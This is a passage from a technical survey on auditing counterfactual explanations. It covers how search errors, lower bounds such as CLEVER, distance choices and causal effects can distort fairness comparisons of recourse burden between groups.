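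Bisection finds one crossing, which may not be the closest to the factual. Suppose the reported counterfactual is at a distance of 0.08 from the factual, and on the line between them the model approves cases from 0.02 to 0.03 and again from 0.06 onwards. The model rejects the midpoint, at 0.04, so the bisection continues between 0.04 and 0.08 and ends at 0.06, missing the crossing at 0.02. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew lines between pairs of ship photographs that their network had classified correctly, and 11% of the lines left the "ship" region and came back.

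To look for earlier crossings, the auditor can query evenly spaced points along the line before bisecting. If a Lipschitz bound $L$ on the score is known, the auditor can also use these queries to prove that there is no crossing between two neighbouring points. Suppose the points are a distance $s$ apart and their scores fall short of the threshold by $a$ and $b$. If $a + b > Ls$, the model cannot approve anything between them on the line. The proof does not cover cases off the line.

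### Undoing the changes

The auditor can also return some of the changed features to their original values and query the model again. If the decision is still an approval, the new case is a closer counterfactual under any of the usual distances, because undoing a change removes its contribution to the distance.

Five changed features have $2^5 - 2 = 30$ non-empty proper subsets, so 30 queries can test every way of keeping only some of the changes. Ten changed features need 1,022 queries and twenty need more than a million. Undoing the changes one at a time takes only ten or twenty queries, but it leaves most subsets untested.

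Undoing changes one at a time can miss a closer counterfactual when features interact. Suppose the invented lender also records each applicant's occupation and type of employer, and rejects any application in which the two do not match. A nurse at a hospital receives a counterfactual in which she has higher savings and is a teacher at a school. Undoing the increase in savings leaves her with too few points. Undoing only the occupation makes her a nurse at a school, and undoing only the employer makes her a teacher at a hospital, and the lender rejects both, so every change looks necessary. But if the auditor undoes the occupation and employer together, the lender approves her with only her savings changed.

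Single reversals are sufficient if the model is monotone in the changes, meaning that adding a change never turns an approval into a rejection. Then if undoing one change loses the approval, undoing others as well cannot restore it. If each of the five single reversals loses the approval, this rules out all 30 subsets. If the approval survives some reversals, the auditor can go through the changes once, undoing each and restoring it only if the approval is lost. None of the remaining changes can then be dropped without losing the approval. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) similarly uses monotonicity to compute minimal explanations of a black-box model, with a number of queries that grows polynomially with the number of features.

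A related test is whether some values of a chosen set of features would change the decision while the other features stay fixed. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that this test is monotone for every classifier, because freeing another feature only adds possibilities. However, the test generally requires a solver, since each set of features has many combinations of values. Reversal tries only the old and new values of each feature.

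*CARLA* includes a redundancy score, which counts the changes that could each be undone on their own without losing the new decision. For a neural network on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, which has 11 features, the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues averaged 6.6 such changes and DiCE averaged 0.6. It may not be possible to undo all of these changes together. If a pay rise and extra savings would each be enough alone, the score counts both, but the applicant still needs one of them.

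The order of the steps matters. The original invented lender, which uses only income, savings and open loans, requires 32 points, and the applicant has 24. Suppose that a search reports a counterfactual with an income of £38,000 and savings of £24,000:

| Check | Income | Savings | Points | Range-normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported counterfactual | £38,000 | £24,000 | 40 | 0.110 |
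| Bisect the line to the factual | £35,000 | £14,000 | 32 | 0.055 |
| Undo the income change in the reported case | £32,000 | £24,000 | 34 | 0.050 |
| Bisect from there | £32,000 | £20,000 | 32 | 0.040 |

If an auditor bisects first, they reach a case with exactly 32 points, from which they cannot undo either change. So it is better to try the subsets on the reported counterfactual first, then bisect from each one the model approves.

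### Searching again

The auditor can then rerun the search from many starting points and with several methods, apply the same steps to each result, and keep the smallest distance. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used algorithms from three optimisation packages as well as their own. The algorithms almost always converged to the same point, though for fewer than 5% of images some found a closer one. This agreement is encouraging, but methods that follow the same gradients can share an error. Carlini and colleagues found that random initial steps did not help much when an attack had settled in the wrong place.

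The methods should therefore differ in how they search. Some also stop too early to be useful for measuring distance. DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it, stops soon after crossing it. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that nothing in DeepFool keeps it close to the original input, and proposes an attack that pulls each step back towards that input.

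Another option is to force each new search in a different direction. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) did this for 100 photographs in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, requiring each change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. In many of these directions, the boundary was only slightly farther away than at the closest point they had found. If a lender's model behaved similarly, two searches could find boundary points at almost the same distance but give the applicant unrelated reasons, so agreement on distance would not show that the reasons were right.

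### Why the result is only an upper bound

Every distance in this procedure is the distance to an actual counterfactual, so none can be smaller than the true minimum. Taking the smallest of many such distances can give the auditor a closer estimate of that minimum.

The checks in the table ended at 0.04, the true minimum for the original lender. With the subsidised scheme, the nearest counterfactual would be 0.0125 away. But every case the auditor queried had an income of at least £32,000, too high for the scheme, so the lender would have given the same answers with or without it. The auditor therefore could not tell from those answers which minimum was right.

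The same limitation affects population statistics. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) estimates how much of a region lies within a given distance of the boundary by sampling points and attacking each one. The method counts a point only if the attack succeeds within that distance, so in principle it gives a lower bound on the volume. Similarly, an auditor who counts the rejected people with a known counterfactual within 0.05 will tend to underestimate how many are that close to approval.

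### When queries are expensive

Some model owners charge for each query or limit their number. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) proposes a search for this situation that needs only the model's decisions. The search fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the cases queried so far, which gives an estimated probability of approval for every other case and a measure of uncertainty. It uses both to choose the query expected to most improve a score that combines closeness to the factual with closeness to the estimated boundary. It then updates the statistical model and repeats. The search also favours small changes and discards cases that look like outliers.

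One of its rivals is Growing Spheres, which samples random cases at increasing distances from the factual until the decision changes. Guerrero and Rojas compared them on random forests, by explaining one case 100 times and by explaining 100 different cases. These are average results for three datasets:

| Test | Dataset | ACE: queries | ACE: distance | Growing Spheres: queries | Growing Spheres: distance |
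|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Diabetes | 71 | 34.1 | 28,013 | 5.5 |
| One case | Blood donation | 54 | 2,036 | 6,313 | 1.15 |
| One case | Software faults | 56 | 627 | 139,093 | 27.7 |
| 100 cases | Diabetes | 72 | 2.5 | 27,463 | 3.2 |
| 100 cases | Blood donation | 63 | 1.8 | 30,633 | 0.7 |
| 100 cases | Software faults | 57 | 4.1 | 79,763 | 9.6 |

In the single-case tests, ACE saved nearly all the queries but returned much more distant counterfactuals. Those tests measure distance in the features' original units, so features with large values dominate, whereas ACE's search divides each feature by its standard deviation. The tests on 100 cases also divide by the standard deviation, and in them ACE found closer counterfactuals on two of the three datasets. ACE's rule against outliers may also exclude some of the nearest cases.

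These results suggest that an auditor can use ACE to get an initial upper bound with few queries. In the first row, though, that bound is more than six times the distance Growing Spheres found. The Gaussian process's estimate of the boundary cannot give a lower bound, because the real model may behave differently between the queried cases.

### The first-order distance

Gradients provide an estimate of the distance that does not depend on finding a counterfactual. Write $g(x)$ for the model's score minus its threshold, so that $g$ is zero on the boundary. The first-order distance is

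$$d_1(x) = \frac{|g(x)|}{\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert}$$

This applies the exact formula for a linear model to any model with a gradient. For Euclidean distance, the denominator is the length of the gradient. For L1 distance, it is the gradient's largest entry in absolute value, because the smallest change that reaches the boundary alters only the feature with the most effect per unit of change. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the Euclidean version by approximating the boundary with a tangent plane.

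The formula is exact for the original invented lender. The applicant is 8 points short, and the gradient's largest entry is for savings, at 200 points per full range. The minimum range-normalised L1 distance is therefore 8/200 = 0.04.

The formula fails if the lender reports a probability instead of points. Suppose the lender converts the total $t$ into $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(t-32)})$ and approves anyone with a probability of at least 0.5. The decisions and the boundary stay the same. The applicant's probability is about 0.0003, so it has to rise by almost 0.5. But the curve is nearly flat near the applicant, so one more point adds only about 0.0003. The first-order distance is therefore about 7.5, which is almost 190 times the true distance and larger than the distance between any two of the lender's applicants.

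The estimate can also be too small when the score rises more slowly farther from the factual. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared it with the distance to the closest boundary points they could find for a 12-layer network that distinguished ships from planes. The estimate was about half that distance for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and too small by a factor of 20 or more for some of the others. The first-order distance is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

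The gradient was much more useful as a search direction. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed it until the decision changed, and the point they reached was on average 1.06 times as far away as the closest one they knew of. But for 7% of the data, this line left the set of possible images before it reached the boundary. The distance to a counterfactual found this way is a true upper bound on the distance to the closest one, and finding it takes only a few extra queries.

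To turn the formula into a lower bound, the auditor would need to limit its error. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) derives a condition of this kind. If the error of the straight-line approximation is at most $\omega(r)$ everywhere within a distance $r$, then no counterfactual exists within $r$ as long as

$$|g(x)| > r\,\lVert \nabla g(x) \rVert + \omega(r)$$

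Without a value for $\omega(r)$, a small gradient and a score far from the threshold do not rule out a nearby counterfactual.

### Boundary distance and local support

*A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) used the first-order distance to study why equally accurate models can behave very differently in a counterfactual search. In each model, a pretrained network, the encoder, turned an image or text into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier, the head, made the decision from that list. The search started from this list and had limits on how far it could move and how many steps it could take.

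Two models for recognising handwritten digits differed by one percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in how often the search changed their decisions. Scale may explain some of this gap, since the search radius was the same for both models and their encoders may spread cases out differently. A second experiment avoided that problem by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the head from different random starting values. For one model that classified films from posters and plot summaries, accuracy varied by at most 2 points across the retrained heads, while the search's success rate varied by up to 59.

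Gemou and colleagues also measured local support, using the distance from a case to its 20th-nearest example of the target class. The search succeeded more often when the boundary was close and target-class examples were nearby. Boundary distance predicted whether the search succeeded and how far it moved the case much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the predictions further.

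Retraining a model can change its recourse distances even if its accuracy barely changes, so an auditor needs to repeat the checks for each new version. A search is most likely to fail for people who are far from both the boundary and any approved applicants, so they deserve more attempts. This evidence is limited to linear heads and to distances between encoded cases rather than between applicants' actual features.

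### CLEVER

Anyone who knows the steepest gradient in the neighbourhood can compute a valid lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. If the gradient's size is at most $L$ everywhere within a distance $R$ of the factual, no counterfactual can be closer than the smaller of $|g(x)|/L$ and $R$. For the lender that reports probabilities, the curve is steepest at the boundary, where the probability rises at a rate of 0.25 per point. This gives a lower bound of about 0.01, which is correct but only a quarter of the true distance.

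The steepest gradient of a large neural network is hard to find. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a statistical estimate called CLEVER. They computed gradients at random points around the input, in 500 batches of 1,024, and kept the steepest from each batch. Extreme value theory describes how such maxima are distributed. CLEVER fits one of these distributions, the reverse Weibull, to the maxima and uses its finite upper limit as the estimate of $L$.

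Weng and colleagues found that the distribution fitted nearly all their samples well, and that the scores were usually below the distances of adversarial examples found by known attacks. But a score above such a distance cannot be a lower bound, and this happened for 25% of images on the image classifier Inception-v3 with the least likely class as the target. Weng and colleagues describe these excesses as fairly small. On a small network for colour photographs, with the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.599 and the attack's average distance was only 0.262.

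Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample rounds the input before passing it to an ordinary network. The network's score then changes only in jumps, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER therefore samples only zero gradients and rates the network as extremely robust, although the network is about as easy to fool as before. Replacing the jumps with very steep, narrow ramps makes the function satisfy CLEVER's assumptions, but random points will still almost always miss the ramps. Goodfellow also warned that numerical rounding can hide gradients in practice, and that CLEVER would not detect this.

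This is a case of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients are little help in finding them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for ways to measure it without designing a special attack for each network.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they had designed CLEVER for people who can see how the network works. Such a person can skip the rounding step when computing gradients, since rounding barely changes the input. They tested this on a 121-layer network. With the runner-up class as the target, the average score was 0.142 for the original network, 0.102 with rounding and 0.115 with image compression, so masking did not inflate the score.

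The reply deals with rounding steps that the auditor knows about. It does not answer the more general objection, because random samples can miss any small region where the score changes quickly, and the distribution fitted to those samples does not account for the regions they missed. It also offers little help to an auditor who can only query the model. For a random forest, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, CLEVER would return the radius it had searched.

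### Sampling inside the ball

An auditor without gradients can sample random cases from the ball of everything within the reported distance. If one of them changes the decision, it is a closer counterfactual. If none does, the auditor can limit the share of the ball's volume that leads to approval. When that share is $v$, the chance that $n$ independent, evenly distributed cases all miss it is $(1-v)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

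$$v = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if the model rejects all of 10,000 random cases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it approves at most about 0.03% of the ball.

That sounds reassuring, but with many features most of a ball's volume is close to its surface. A smaller ball with the same centre and $q$ times the radius contains only $q^d$ of the volume, where $d$ is the number of features. The table shows how large an inner ball can be and still contain just 0.03% of the volume:

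| Features | Radius of the inner ball, as a share of the full radius |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 100 | 92% |

If a model with 20 features approved every case within two-thirds of the reported distance, except the factual itself, 10,000 random samples would still have a 5% chance of finding none of those cases. Keeping that chance at 5% would take about three million samples if the approved region extended to only half the reported distance, and about $3 \times 10^{20}$ if it extended to a tenth. A real model is unlikely to behave this way, but a closer counterfactual could lie in a much smaller approved region, which random samples are even less likely to find.

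The problem also arises with curved boundaries. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that the size of random noise needed to change the decision still grows with $\sqrt{d}$ if the boundary is not too curved. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, obtains the same scaling for several kinds of noise.

Searching within a set of randomly chosen directions works much better than random choice alone. *Robustness of classifiers* also shows that the smallest change within $m$ randomly chosen directions is roughly $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the true minimum. With 100 features, this factor is about 10 for one direction and 2 for 25. An auditor with a limited number of queries should therefore use most of them on searches and treat a run of random rejections as weak evidence.

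## How does an error in distance become a wrong verdict on fairness?

The distance a search finds is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual, and the size of the overestimate varies from person to person. Fairness auditors average these distances within each group and compare the averages. If the search overestimates distances more for one group than for another, the comparison can show a gap that does not exist or hide a real one.

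### Burden and fairness of recourse

Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, credit one earlier paper with introducing the idea of comparing groups by their recourse and another with formalizing it.

The first was *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018), which trained a model on German credit data without the applicants' gender, then compared rejected men and women who had the same actual outcome and a similar predicted risk. The size of the change needed for approval could still differ between the two groups. Another experiment trained one credit model on people of all ages and a second on the same data without anyone under 35, with both set to approve 10% of people. To win approval, the median young adult had to move at least one feature by 14 percentiles under the first model and by 66 under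 the second. The models were linear, so an exact solver could find the smallest change that would get each person approved, and a weak search cannot explain these differences.

Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019), in *CERTIFAI*, gave the group average its name, burden:

$$\text{Burden}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in g}\left[d(x, c^{*})\right]$$

Here $g$ is a group of people with an unfavourable decision and $c^{*}$ is the closest counterfactual for person $x$. Sharma and colleagues trained a neural network on the Adult income data and reported a higher burden for people recorded as Black or "Other" than for the remaining race groups. They searched for $c^{*}$ with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random counterfactuals, then repeatedly alters them, recombines them and keeps the closest. This search is not guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual, so the published burdens are averages of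 upper bounds on the true distances. Readers cannot tell from the paper how much of the difference between the races came from the search.

*Equalizing Recourse Across Groups* (Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a person's recourse as the minimum distance to a favourable decision. A classifier is fair in this sense if the average distances for the rejected members of two groups differ by at most a chosen amount. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues built this condition into the training of classifiers that have a formula for the distance to the decision boundary. They acknowledged that nobody can calculate the exact distance for black-box models.

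Fairness of recourse is separate from the more familiar fairness of approval rates. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues show this with a model that has a single feature and approves anyone with a positive value. The feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in both groups, but its variance is 1 in one group and 10 in the other. The model approves half of each group. The average distance of the rejected half from the boundary is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, where $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. This gives 0.80 for the first group and 2.52 for the second, so rejected members of the second group have to move more than three times as far on average.

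von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, use a version with variances of 1 and 4 and a model that is always right. It passes several standard tests of fair prediction, although one group's burden is twice the other's. They point out that changing the model is little help here, because only a model that approved everyone or no one would make recourse perfectly equal.

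### The error in a measured gap

With one feature, the distance to the boundary is obvious, but a real audit usually finds it by search. The argument below about how this search affects a comparison between groups is not from these papers, but it relies only on the definitions.

Let $t_i$ be the true distance from person $i$ to the nearest valid counterfactual that meets the constraints, $r_i$ the distance that the search returns, and $o_i = r_i - t_i$ the overshoot. If the search uses the same distance function and constraints as the definition of $t_i$, then $o_i$ is never negative, because the search can't find a valid counterfactual closer than the nearest one. A search that ignored a constraint, for example by lowering an applicant's age, could return a distance below the true one.

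Averaging over the rejected members of groups A and B gives

$$\bar r_B - \bar r_A = (\bar t_B - \bar t_A) + (\bar o_B - \bar o_A)$$

The measured gap is the true gap plus the difference in mean overshoot.

Overshoots are never negative, so they cannot cancel within a group the way positive and negative measurement errors often do in a large sample. As the group grows, its mean overshoot approaches the expected overshoot for that search, model and group, which is zero only if the search is practically always exact.

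Suppose there is no true gap between the groups, but the search overshoots by 0.09 more on average in group B, and reported distances have a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group. With 50 people per group, the audit finds a gap of about 0.09, with a 95% margin of error of 0.06. With 5,000 people per group, the margin falls to 0.006, which makes the result look much more convincing even though the search's overshoot still causes the entire gap.

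If both groups have the same mean overshoot, the error cancels out of the gap between them. An equal percentage overshoot enlarges the gap instead. If the search overshoots by 30% for everyone, true burdens of 0.30 and 0.36 become 0.39 and 0.468, so the gap grows from 0.06 to 0.078. The same group still has the larger burden, but if the largest permitted gap is 0.07, the model would pass on the true distances and fail on the reported ones. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) defines recourse fairness with such a limit. Its definition includes the search algorithm as well as the model, so a verdict applies only to the two together.

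Overshoot is likely to differ between groups, partly because some groups have less data than others. For example, a search might return the closest approved person of the same sex. If the data contain a tenth as many approved women as approved men, spread evenly over five other features, then neighbouring approved women are $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6, times as far apart as neighbouring approved men. The search will therefore tend to overshoot more for women, even if the model treats both sexes identically.

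The shape of the boundary can also make the search less accurate for one group than for the other. In the earlier example of a lender with a subsidised scheme for low incomes, the search missed the scheme and overshot the true distance by 0.0275 for an applicant who earned slightly too much to qualify. If many members of one group but few of the other were in that position, the same search would be much less accurate for the first group.

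### False, hidden and reversed gaps

In these invented audits, each overshoot is a percentage of the group's true burden:

| Audit | True burden, A and B | Overshoot, A and B | Reported burden, A and B | True gap (B − A) | Measured gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 10% and 40% | 0.33 and 0.42 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.30 and 0.36 | 40% and 17% | 0.42 and 0.42 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 and 0.36 | 40% and 10% | 0.42 and 0.40 | 0.06 | −0.02 |

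In the first audit, the auditor would find bias in a model that treats the groups alike, and in the second would miss real unequal treatment. In the third, the auditor would conclude that the wrong group is worse off, and a lender who tried to correct the problem might make it worse. The errors of common search methods can be large enough to cause these mistakes. On random forests, some of these methods returned counterfactuals at more than twice the minimum distance on average.

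Replacing the search with a formula does not avoid the problem. *FaiR-N* (Sharma, Gee and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to train neural networks that are fairer in their recourse. Exact distances would have required too much computation during training, so the method uses the difference between the network's two raw scores, one for approval and one for rejection. Near the boundary, this difference equals the distance only where it changes by about one unit per unit of distance. Suppose two groups are both 0.3 from the boundary, but the difference changes by 10 units per unit of distance near one group and by 20 near the other. The formula gives 3 for the first group and 6 for the second, so the second appears to be twice as far away. Unlike overshoot, this error can go in either direction, so the result is not an upper bound on the distance. The researchers checked their networks by measuring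 burden again with counterfactuals from the *CERTIFAI* search, which avoids the problem of scale but can overshoot.

### Bounds on the true gap

Certified lower bounds let an auditor work out how large the error in a measured gap could be. This too follows from the definitions. If $l_i$ is a certified lower bound for person $i$, then $l_i \leq t_i \leq r_i$. Averaging these inequalities over each group and subtracting gives

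$$\bar l_B - \bar r_A \;\leq\; \bar t_B - \bar t_A \;\leq\; \bar r_B - \bar l_A$$

Suppose the auditor in the first example obtains lower bounds that average 0.29 for group A and 0.28 for group B. The reported distances average 0.33 and 0.42. The true gap, B minus A, is then between 0.28 − 0.33 = −0.05 and 0.42 − 0.29 = 0.13. The measured gap was 0.09, but the auditor does not know which group is worse off, because the true gap could be negative or positive.

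The interval is 0.18 wide, with 0.04 from group A and 0.14 from group B, so more work on group B is likely to help most. If a verifier raised group B's mean lower bound above 0.33, the auditor would have proved that group B is worse off. If better searches brought group B's mean reported distance below 0.29, the auditor would have proved that group A is worse off. Neither can happen in this example because the true burdens are equal. More work would instead shrink the interval toward zero, and the auditor could eventually say that any gap is too small to matter. An exact method with a tolerance of 0.001 for every person would leave an interval at most 0.002 wide.

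If such a method is too slow to run on thousands of people, the auditor can run the search on everyone and the exact method on a random sample from each group. The sample gives an estimate of each group's mean overshoot, which the auditor subtracts from that group's reported burden. If overshoots have a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group, 100 exact answers per group are enough to estimate the difference in mean overshoot to within about 0.014, with 95% confidence. This correction works for a group mean but would be unreliable for any one person.

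The sample has to stay random, though. If the auditor drops everyone for whom the solver runs out of time, the remaining people may be those closest to the boundary, where the search may behave differently. It is safer to keep the unfinished cases and use their lower and upper bounds.

### People for whom the search finds nothing

So far we have assumed that every rejected person has a reported distance. When a search fails for some people, the average over the others can be lower than the true burden, even when no individual distance is too small.

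Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 rejected members. Everyone in group A is 0.30 from approval. In group B, 70 people are at 0.20 and 30 are at 0.60, so its true burden is 0.32. Suppose also that the search is exact whenever it succeeds, but fails for the 30 distant people. The measured burden is then 0.30 for group A and 0.20 for group B, so group B appears much better off when it is slightly worse off.

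A failed search can mean either that the person has no recourse or that the search missed it, and Ustun and colleagues warn against assuming the first. If the person has no recourse, there is no finite distance to average. Kavouras and colleagues assign such people a fixed maximum instead, which keeps them in the comparison, but the verdict can depend on the maximum chosen. In the example, a maximum of 0.5 gives group B a burden of 0.29, just below group A's, while a maximum of 1 gives it 0.44, which is above group A's.

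Counting the people who can realistically reach the outcome they want avoids this choice. Kavouras and colleagues describe ten employees, five from each of two races, whom a model does not recommend for promotion. The burden is 2.0 for the first race and 2.2 for the second, so the second seems worse off. Its burden is higher because of one person at a distance of 6; the other four average 1.25. If changes larger than 2 are unrealistic, 60% of the first race and 80% of the second can reach a promotion, which makes the first race worse off by this count.

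The example also shows how sensitive a mean is to a single search error. If the outlier's true distance were 5 and the search had overshot by 1, the two burdens would be equal. The share within reach would not change, since 5 is also more than 2.

Search errors can still distort these shares, but an auditor can bound them without inventing a distance for anyone. A person with a valid counterfactual inside the limit certainly has recourse within it, and a person whose certified lower bound is above the limit certainly does not. Everyone else is undecided. Suppose this gives the following results:

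| Group | Counterfactual found within the limit | Proved to be beyond it | Undecided | Possible share within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 70% to 80% |
| B | 50% | 35% | 15% | 50% to 65% |

Group A is better off by at least five percentage points, even though 10% of its members and 15% of group B's are still undecided. The choice of limit is a matter of judgement, so it makes sense to compare the shares at several limits. *FACEGroup* (2024) reports what share of a group its counterfactuals cover at a range of costs. It also divides groups into subgroups, because a group's average burden can hide large differences among its members.

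### Small samples

Even exact distances may not give a reliable comparison between groups if the sample is small. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) found a valid counterfactual for every person they studied, so their averages have no missing cases. But their German credit test data contained only 14 rejected people from the group they treated as disadvantaged and 22 from the other. If individual distances have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% margin of error for the gap in average distance between groups of this size is about 0.10.

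Their measure of the gap adds a further bias because it replaces negative values of the disadvantaged group's excess burden with zero. If there were no true gap, the plain difference would by chance be positive in about half of all samples and negative in the other half, averaging zero. With negative values set to zero, the average is about 0.4 standard errors, which is 0.02 in this example. An auditor who averages such results over several datasets could therefore find a small disadvantage where none exists. Reporting the signed difference with a confidence interval would avoid this.

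Comparing many groups has a similar effect. In a case study on the Adult data that they call preliminary, von Kügelgen and colleagues formed eight groups from sex, age and nationality, sampled ten rejected people from each, and reported the largest difference in average distance between any two groups. If individual distances followed a normal distribution, the largest difference between such small samples would average about 0.9 of a standard deviation even if all eight populations were identical.

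Sampling error adds to search error. If the auditor with the interval from −0.05 to 0.13 had studied only 50 people per group, and the lower bounds varied as much as the reported distances, the interval for the wider population would be roughly −0.11 to 0.19.

### A distance function that misjudges effort

Proving every distance exactly would not help if the distance function is a poor measure of effort. The original invented lender's applicant could reach approval with £8,000 more income or £16,000 more savings. Suppose that this is true of two groups of rejected applicants. One consists of pensioners, who have a fixed income and can change only their savings. The other consists of workers who can raise their income but not save any more. The true burdens are:

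| Distance function | Pensioners (savings) | Workers (income) |
|---|---|---|
| Range-normalised L1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| MAD-weighted L1 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The workers are twice as far from approval as the pensioners by the first measure, but the pensioners are four times as far away as the workers by the second. Both rows are exact, so more checking cannot show which group the model treats worse.

Kavouras and colleagues therefore propose some tests that need no cost function. In one, a model is fair if both groups have the same number of actions that work for at least, say, half their members. This avoids comparing a pound of income with a pound of savings. But the auditor still has to choose which actions to list, and splitting one action into several similar ones would change the count.

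### Causal effects

A distance also doesn't account for what happens after a person acts. In the earlier example, a pay rise of £6,000 was enough for approval because it also led to £4,000 in extra savings. Suppose this holds for members of group A, but members of group B have higher living costs and save nothing extra. An applicant from group B with the same features as one from group A would then need a rise of £8,000. The two applicants' nearest counterfactuals are equally far away, so a comparison of burdens shows no difference between the groups.

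von Kügelgen and colleagues replace the distance with the cost of the cheapest action that leads to approval once its effects on other features are taken into account. This requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others. In simulations, they found no clear relationship between the two kinds of gap. On one artificial dataset, a logistic regression had a distance gap of 0.64 and a causal cost gap of 0.57. A second logistic regression, which used different inputs, had a smaller distance gap, 0.35, but a larger cost gap, 0.77. An auditor who looked only at distance would have preferred the second.

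In their case study on the Adult data, older women from outside the United States were the worst off by both distance and causal cost. The largest distance gap (0.89) was between them and older American men, while the largest cost gap (33.32, on a different scale) was between them and older American women.

The cost gap also shows how hard it is to avoid depending on the choice of distance function. In the paper's examples of individual advice, some people need a professional degree, at a cost of about 6. Others need to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of between 61 and 68, which in every case is exactly the number of extra hours. An hour of work per week apparently counts as much as a step of education, so the cost gap may largely reflect which groups need to work longer hours to change the model's decision.

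A causal model also lets us compare a person with the same person in another group, which can reveal unfairness that no group average would show. In a theoretical example from the same paper, each person has a single feature that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the classifier approves those with 1. Both groups have the same approval rate and the same burden. But the feature depends on group membership, so that every rejected person would have had a 1 and been approved if they had belonged to the other group.

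Kavouras and colleagues consider this kind of comparison impractical because it depends on strong causal assumptions. The objection is reasonable, since data alone are rarely enough to determine how a person's savings would have developed in a different life. An auditor can still use a rough causal model to check whether a verdict based on distance holds under plausible assumptions about how features affect each other.

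### Averages over rejected people only

Burden, the average cost of recourse among the people a model rejects, does not measure how many people need recourse. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two groups of equal size. The model rejects 100 members of one group and 1,000 members of the other, and the burden is 0.1 in both. Recourse is fair by the usual definition, although ten times as many people in the second group need it.

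They propose averaging over the whole group and counting approved people as zero:

$$C_g = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid \text{rejected}, g] \times (1 - \text{approval rate of } g)$$

If each group had 2,000 members, this would give 0.005 for the first and 0.05 for the second. *FaiR-N* also sets the distance of approved people to zero in its training formula.

Some of the people a lender rejects would have repaid the loan, and Barrainkua and colleagues think it particularly unfair to ask them to change in order to correct the lender's mistake. Their second measure, social burden, covers only people who deserve approval:

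$$B_g = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid \text{deserving but rejected}, g] \times (1 - \text{approval rate among the deserving in } g)$$

Social burden differs from ordinary burden, although the literature sometimes uses the same word for both. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes another measure that combines burden with the rate of wrongful rejections. In *CERTIFAI*, Sharma and colleagues instead kept only people whose predictions were correct, which excludes everyone who was wrongly rejected.

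Barrainkua and colleagues also object to judging fairness by gaps alone, because a gap can close when everyone does badly. They trained one network on the Adult data normally and another with more weight on deserving people who would need large changes to be approved. With one of their search methods, the second network reduced the social burden of the worst-off racial group from 4.56 to 3.01, and the gap between racial groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85. The groups' burdens were almost equal under the first network, so every group was better off under the second, but an auditor who looked only at gaps would have chosen the first. In another test, a standard correction made approval rates among deserving men and women exactly equal by approving almost none of either, and the corrected model was still 80% accurate.

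These measures are still subject to overshoot, because the distances in the experiments came from three search methods that do not guarantee the shortest distance. Equal mean overshoots in two groups also no longer cancel if their rejection rates differ, because each overshoot is multiplied by its group's rate. If the search overshoots by 0.05 on average in both groups, and the model rejects 20% of one and 60% of the other, the error adds 0.01 to the first group's $C_g$ and 0.03 to the second's. An auditor can bound each group's true $C_g$ by multiplying its mean certified lower bound and its mean reported distance by its rejection rate. For social burden, the averages must cover only the deserving people whom the model rejected, and the multiplier is the rejection rate among the deserving. That calculation also requires knowing who deserved approval, which lenders seldom find out about people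 they turned away.

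## How much do fairness findings depend on the method of search?

The measured gap between two groups can grow, shrink or change sign when an auditor changes the search method, even though the model and the people stay the same. The most direct evidence comes from Cavus and Yardimci, who ran three search methods on five datasets.

### One audit with three search methods

Four of the datasets concern credit (German Credit, Taiwan Credit, FICO and Give Me Some Credit), and the fifth is the Adult income data. Cavus and Yardimci split each into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, by sex, age or length of credit history. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, which adds small trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They then took up to 50 rejected people from each group and ran three searches for each person:

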